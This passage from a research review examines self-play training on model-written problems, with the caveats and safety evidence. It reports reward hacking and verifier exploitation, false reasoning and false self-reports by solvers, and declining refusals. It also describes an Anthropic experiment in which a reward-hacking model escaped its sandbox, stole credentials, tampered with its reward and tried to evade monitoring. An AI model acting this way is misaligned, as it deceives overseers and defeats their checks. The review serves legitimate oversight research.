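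This matters because most experiments with self-written problems use Qwen models and public mathematics tests. *Absolute Zero* and J-Zero both reported much smaller gains with the Llama models they tried. SOAR is an exception, since its gains came from a Llama model. Not every reward improves a Qwen model, as the collapsed runs in *Survive or Collapse* show. A useful control would keep the self-written problems but assign the solver's rewards at random, to show how much of a gain depends on correct checking.

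### Noise, chosen checkpoints and repeated experiments

Many differences between methods are small compared with the noise in the tests. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base several times on the same 120 AIME problems, its pass@1 ranged from 8.2% to 10.3%. Retraining with a different random seed adds more variation, and many of the systems have only one training run per setting.

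Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score makes results look better than they are. If the true accuracy doesn't change during training and each measurement has a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten checkpoints will score about three points above the true accuracy on average. GASP and *Self-Questioning Language Models* both chose results this way. Zhang and colleagues instead chose their checkpoint on held-out training problems and removed training problems that also appeared in AIME 2022 or 2023.

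Unequal computing budgets, as in the comparison between SOAR and ordinary training, are a further problem.

Other researchers have rerun R-Zero several times, mostly as a baseline for their own methods. They confirm that it improves a model at first, but Chu and colleagues measured a smaller gain than originally reported, and in the rerun by Li and colleagues the 4B model's gain had almost disappeared by the fifth round. Researchers who propose a competing method have less reason to tune R-Zero carefully, so these reruns may understate how much it improves a model.

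The curves by Chae and colleagues confirm *Absolute Zero*'s gain on the first attempt. Qi and colleagues tested a released 7B *Absolute Zero* model on tasks that its developers had not used. It scored 68.8% on word problems about tables, against 91.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned 7B model, and 5.1% on knights and knaves puzzles, against 18.1%. The two models had been level on the programming and mathematics tests in the original paper. Qi and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because *Absolute Zero* started from a model without instruction tuning. The scores suggest that the gains from self-play were narrower than they appeared on the original tests, but they don't show that self-play made the model worse.

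### What laboratories have disclosed

*Absolute Zero*, R-Zero, SOAR and J-Zero trained models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to much larger commercial models. Two laboratories have described related methods in their own systems. Google DeepMind used a language model to write variants of difficult theorems, then trained AlphaProof on those variants. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes an automated agent that wrote tasks along with the tools and checking programs they needed. DeepSeek kept the roughly 4,400 tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts and used them for reinforcement learning.

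Neither account shows how much training on self-written problems improved the leading general-purpose models of 2026. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what share of the training problems the models wrote, how the laboratories checked those problems, and how the same models performed when trained without them.

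## Verifier exploits and changes in the model's behaviour

Training on self-written problems can change how a model reasons, whether it describes its own work truthfully, and how it responds to harmful requests, because the training updates parameters that these behaviours depend on. Accuracy scores don't show these changes, and a verifier that checks only final answers does nothing to prevent them.

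### Correct answers with false reasoning

Zhao and colleagues give an example from their Llama-3.1-8B run. A program returns True if a text begins with "code" and False otherwise, and the solver must predict its output for "cookie". The solver writes in its reasoning that the first four letters of "cookie" are "code", which would make the output True, but its final answer is False, which is correct. The response therefore qualifies for the full reward, and training on it would reinforce the false reasoning along with the answer. Zhao and colleagues present the response as a sign that the model got better at keeping track of a program's state.

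In another example, the solver writes a correct program from a set of inputs and outputs, then reports on its own check of the program. In that check, it miscalculates two of the five outputs, giving 13 instead of 17 and 0 instead of 5. It suggests that the supplied outputs contain errors, yet concludes that everything matches. The verifier runs the program but doesn't check the report, so the reward neither favours nor discourages false reports.

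Refusals are more vulnerable to this training. None of the self-written problems calls for a refusal, and *Absolute Zero* penalises any response without a properly formatted answer. The solver therefore learns to attempt every task, and it could also do so with requests it should refuse. The system checks each proposed program for safety, but this only protects the computer that runs the program.

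### Steering towards weak checks

If a verifier accepts some wrong answers on 2% of the problems in a fixed collection, the solver can earn undeserved rewards on at most that 2%. A proposer can raise this share by writing more of the weakly checked problems. If those problems earned the proposer higher rewards than others, and each update multiplied their odds by 1.1, they would grow from 2% to about 71% of its output after 50 updates. This can happen even if the proposer doesn't recognise the weakness, because training makes any kind of problem more common if it earns a high reward.

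A difficulty reward rewards the proposer for a weakly checked problem as long as only some of the solver's wrong answers pass the check. Once the solver exploits the weakness on every attempt, the proposer gets no reward for that problem and does better by finding another weakness. This limits how long a single exploit is rewarded, but it can also keep the proposer moving from one exploit to the next.

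The proposers that padded theorems or wrote problems to suit a quirk of HiGHS exploited measures of difficulty rather than checks on answers. These cases show that a model can learn to exploit such measures, but not how often it would learn to exploit a verifier. A proof checker or a comparison with a program's real output leaves little room for false answers, while tests written by the proposer or scores from a judge leave more.

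### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Llama run, the model reasoned about designing a "ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be extremely hard to deduce. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and describe the reasoning as unexpected and potentially unsafe. They report several instances of worrying reasoning from this model and conclude that self-improving systems still need oversight.

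This evidence is anecdotal, because Zhao and colleagues print one passage and describe such cases only as occasional, without a count or a comparison with the untrained model. The wording also resembles the proposer's prompt, where the model is told to write a program that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning" and that a "test subject" will receive as an IQ test. The caption doesn't name the role, but the model was probably acting as proposer and exaggerating its instructions. The passage doesn't establish that the model had any lasting aim, and it shows no harmful action.

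### Safety tests before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes systematically. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution". Among other systems, they tested four published *Absolute Zero* models and the Qwen2.5 models those were trained from.

HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench are collections of harmful requests. For these, the table gives the share of responses that a judging model rated safe. RedCode-Gen consists of requests for malicious software, and the last column gives the share that the model refused.

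| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

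Every score fell. The smallest drop, on HEx-PHI, was eight of 300 requests and could be chance. The drops of 6 to 9 points on SALAD-Bench are far too large to be chance, because it contains about 21,000 requests.

The largest change is in refusals to write malicious software. The 7B Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and only one afterwards. But a response counts as a refusal only if the model clearly declines, so writing useless code also counts as failing to refuse. In another of the study's experiments, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B saved lessons from earlier programming tasks and read them before new ones, with no change to its parameters. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, from 99.4% to 54.4%, while the share of successful attacks rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

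Shao and colleagues also ran the *Absolute Zero* training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models and tested them every ten steps. Safety on HarmBench declined gradually. SEAgent, a model that operates a computer and practises on tasks of increasing difficulty, also became less safe, completing unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for tasks involving reCAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. The 140 cases were spread over ten categories, so results for any one category are unreliable.

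### Does writing the problems cause the decline?

Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow and that later training easily erodes it, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Their *Absolute Zero* results can't fully test this because the starting models were base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Part of the decline in safety could come from the models getting better at answering all kinds of requests.

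*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) deals with this objection by starting from instruction-tuned models of the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. These models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests before training with *Absolute Zero* or EVOL-RL, and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

Refusals fell in much the same way under EVOL-RL, which uses human-written problems, so self-written problems are probably not the main cause. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) supports this, reporting that models can reason their way out of refusing after training on harmless mathematics or programming tasks. It tests models on 313 harmful prompts and counts a response as self-jailbreaking if the answer is unsafe and the reasoning contains at least one sentence in which the model talks itself out of refusing. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on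 either self-written or human-written problems, with the same verifier and number of updates, and compare their refusals.

Truthfulness may also decline. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) tested two self-evolving systems based on Qwen3-8B, one using reinforcement learning and one storing memories. In both, an automated attack on the model's refusals succeeded more often as the system evolved, and scores on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell. The title's claim that safety is "always vanishing" goes well beyond this evidence, which comes from one model and 50 harmful requests.

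*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that save useful procedures as files instead of updating their parameters. Self-improvement increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of 21 combinations of agent and method. An agent could save an unsafe step along with the useful procedure that contained it. This may be easier to undo than a change in parameters, since people can delete a file.

To repair the parameter changes caused by self-training, Shao and colleagues tried a short round of safety training afterwards. The 7B base model gave safe responses to 256 of 400 HarmBench requests before self-training, 238 after it and 251 after the safety training. They call the repair incomplete, although the remaining difference of five requests is within the noise of the test. They don't report whether the repair would last through further self-training.

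### When exploiting a check leads to other misconduct

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a weakness in the check instead of doing the task as intended. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were exploitable. They wanted to see what might happen if a company didn't work hard to prevent and detect reward hacking.

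The model learned to exploit the environments, and this misbehaviour carried over to other situations. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole login credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in these tests.

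The model behaved normally in tests that had no clear grader or where misconduct couldn't earn a reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. They warn that it would be hard to identify the model as misaligned using ordinary behavioural tests.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that misaligned behaviour rose when a model began to exploit its rewards, but not in runs where the model never learned to do so. One remedy was to state in the training prompts that exploiting the check was acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way still exploited the check but scored about as well on alignment tests as models that never had. Another approach was to train a model on synthetic documents until it professed to believe that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this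 belief under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not protect it from broader misalignment.

The Anthropic experiment did not use self-written problems, and its researchers deliberately chose exploitable environments. A proposer that drifted towards problems with weak checks could produce a similar set by accident, but none of these experiments tests whether that happens or whether the same misconduct would follow. Self-written problems would also make prevention harder. Qi, Wright and colleagues recommend attacking training environments to find their weaknesses. People can do this before training if the set of environments is fixed, but they would have to repeat it throughout a run in which the model keeps writing new ones.

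### What overseers can measure during a run

Testing the solver on a fixed set of human-written problems, kept out of training, gives a first warning. If the solver's reward on its own problems keeps rising while its accuracy on the human-written ones stays flat or falls, the solver may be exploiting the verifier or practising something that doesn't carry over. The set has to include the kind of task the model trains on, since the broader test in *Survive or Collapse* missed a collapse in output prediction.

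Measuring the gap between reward and true accuracy requires a second check that the training doesn't use. Overseers could take a random sample of accepted answers at each checkpoint and test them with extra test cases, a different program or a human reader. If none of 300 sampled answers is wrong, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is probably below 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce no errors in 300 only about 5% of the time. The result doesn't cover problems the model writes later, so the sampling has to continue.

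Automatic statistics can help people decide which proposed problems to read. Zhao and colleagues tracked the complexity of the proposer's programs, how much they differed from earlier ones, and how often the same answer recurred. Complexity and variety both rose during training. They also found that the proposer often made programs more convoluted than necessary, while the solver tended to write simpler programs that did the same job. A rising complexity score could therefore reflect padding rather than progress, and someone reading the problems would notice the padding.

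Safety tests at each checkpoint can detect a decline early if the model starts with a high refusal rate. If it refuses 97% of harmful requests, a test of 400 requests has a standard error of about 0.9 points. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, refusals fell by roughly one point every ten steps at first, so testing every ten steps would reveal the decline within about 40 steps. For a base model that responds safely only 64% of the time, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the same decline would take longer to detect. The tests should also include situations in which misconduct earns a score, because Anthropic's model behaved well in situations where it didn't.

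### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

A model's reasoning can reveal what these tests miss. Anthropic's model wrote openly in its reasoning about satisfying the grader. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It reports that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't appear to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI has published tests for tracking monitorability over time, which overseers could run on successive checkpoints.

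Rewards based on a model's reasoning could remove evidence of cheating from that reasoning. If a grader penalised every mention of cheating, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* explains that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning to keep the reasoning monitorable. OpenAI nevertheless discovered that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training of released models. It corrected the affected rewards and reported no clear evidence of harm. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis.

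A verifier that checks only the final answer has an advantage, because it doesn't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look acceptable. Systems that use a language model as a judge, such as J-Zero, would keep this advantage only if the judge were not shown the reasoning. The reasoning also doesn't always explain how the model reached its answer. In the "cookie" example, the solver's reasoning pointed to one answer and the solver gave the other.

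### Stopping or reversing a run

Shao and colleagues recommend logging every self-modification, testing each new version for safety before using it, and keeping versions known to be safe to revert to. But reverting discards whatever the model has learned since. Refusals fall fastest in the first 200 steps, so there may be no checkpoint with both most of the gain in accuracy and the original refusal rate.
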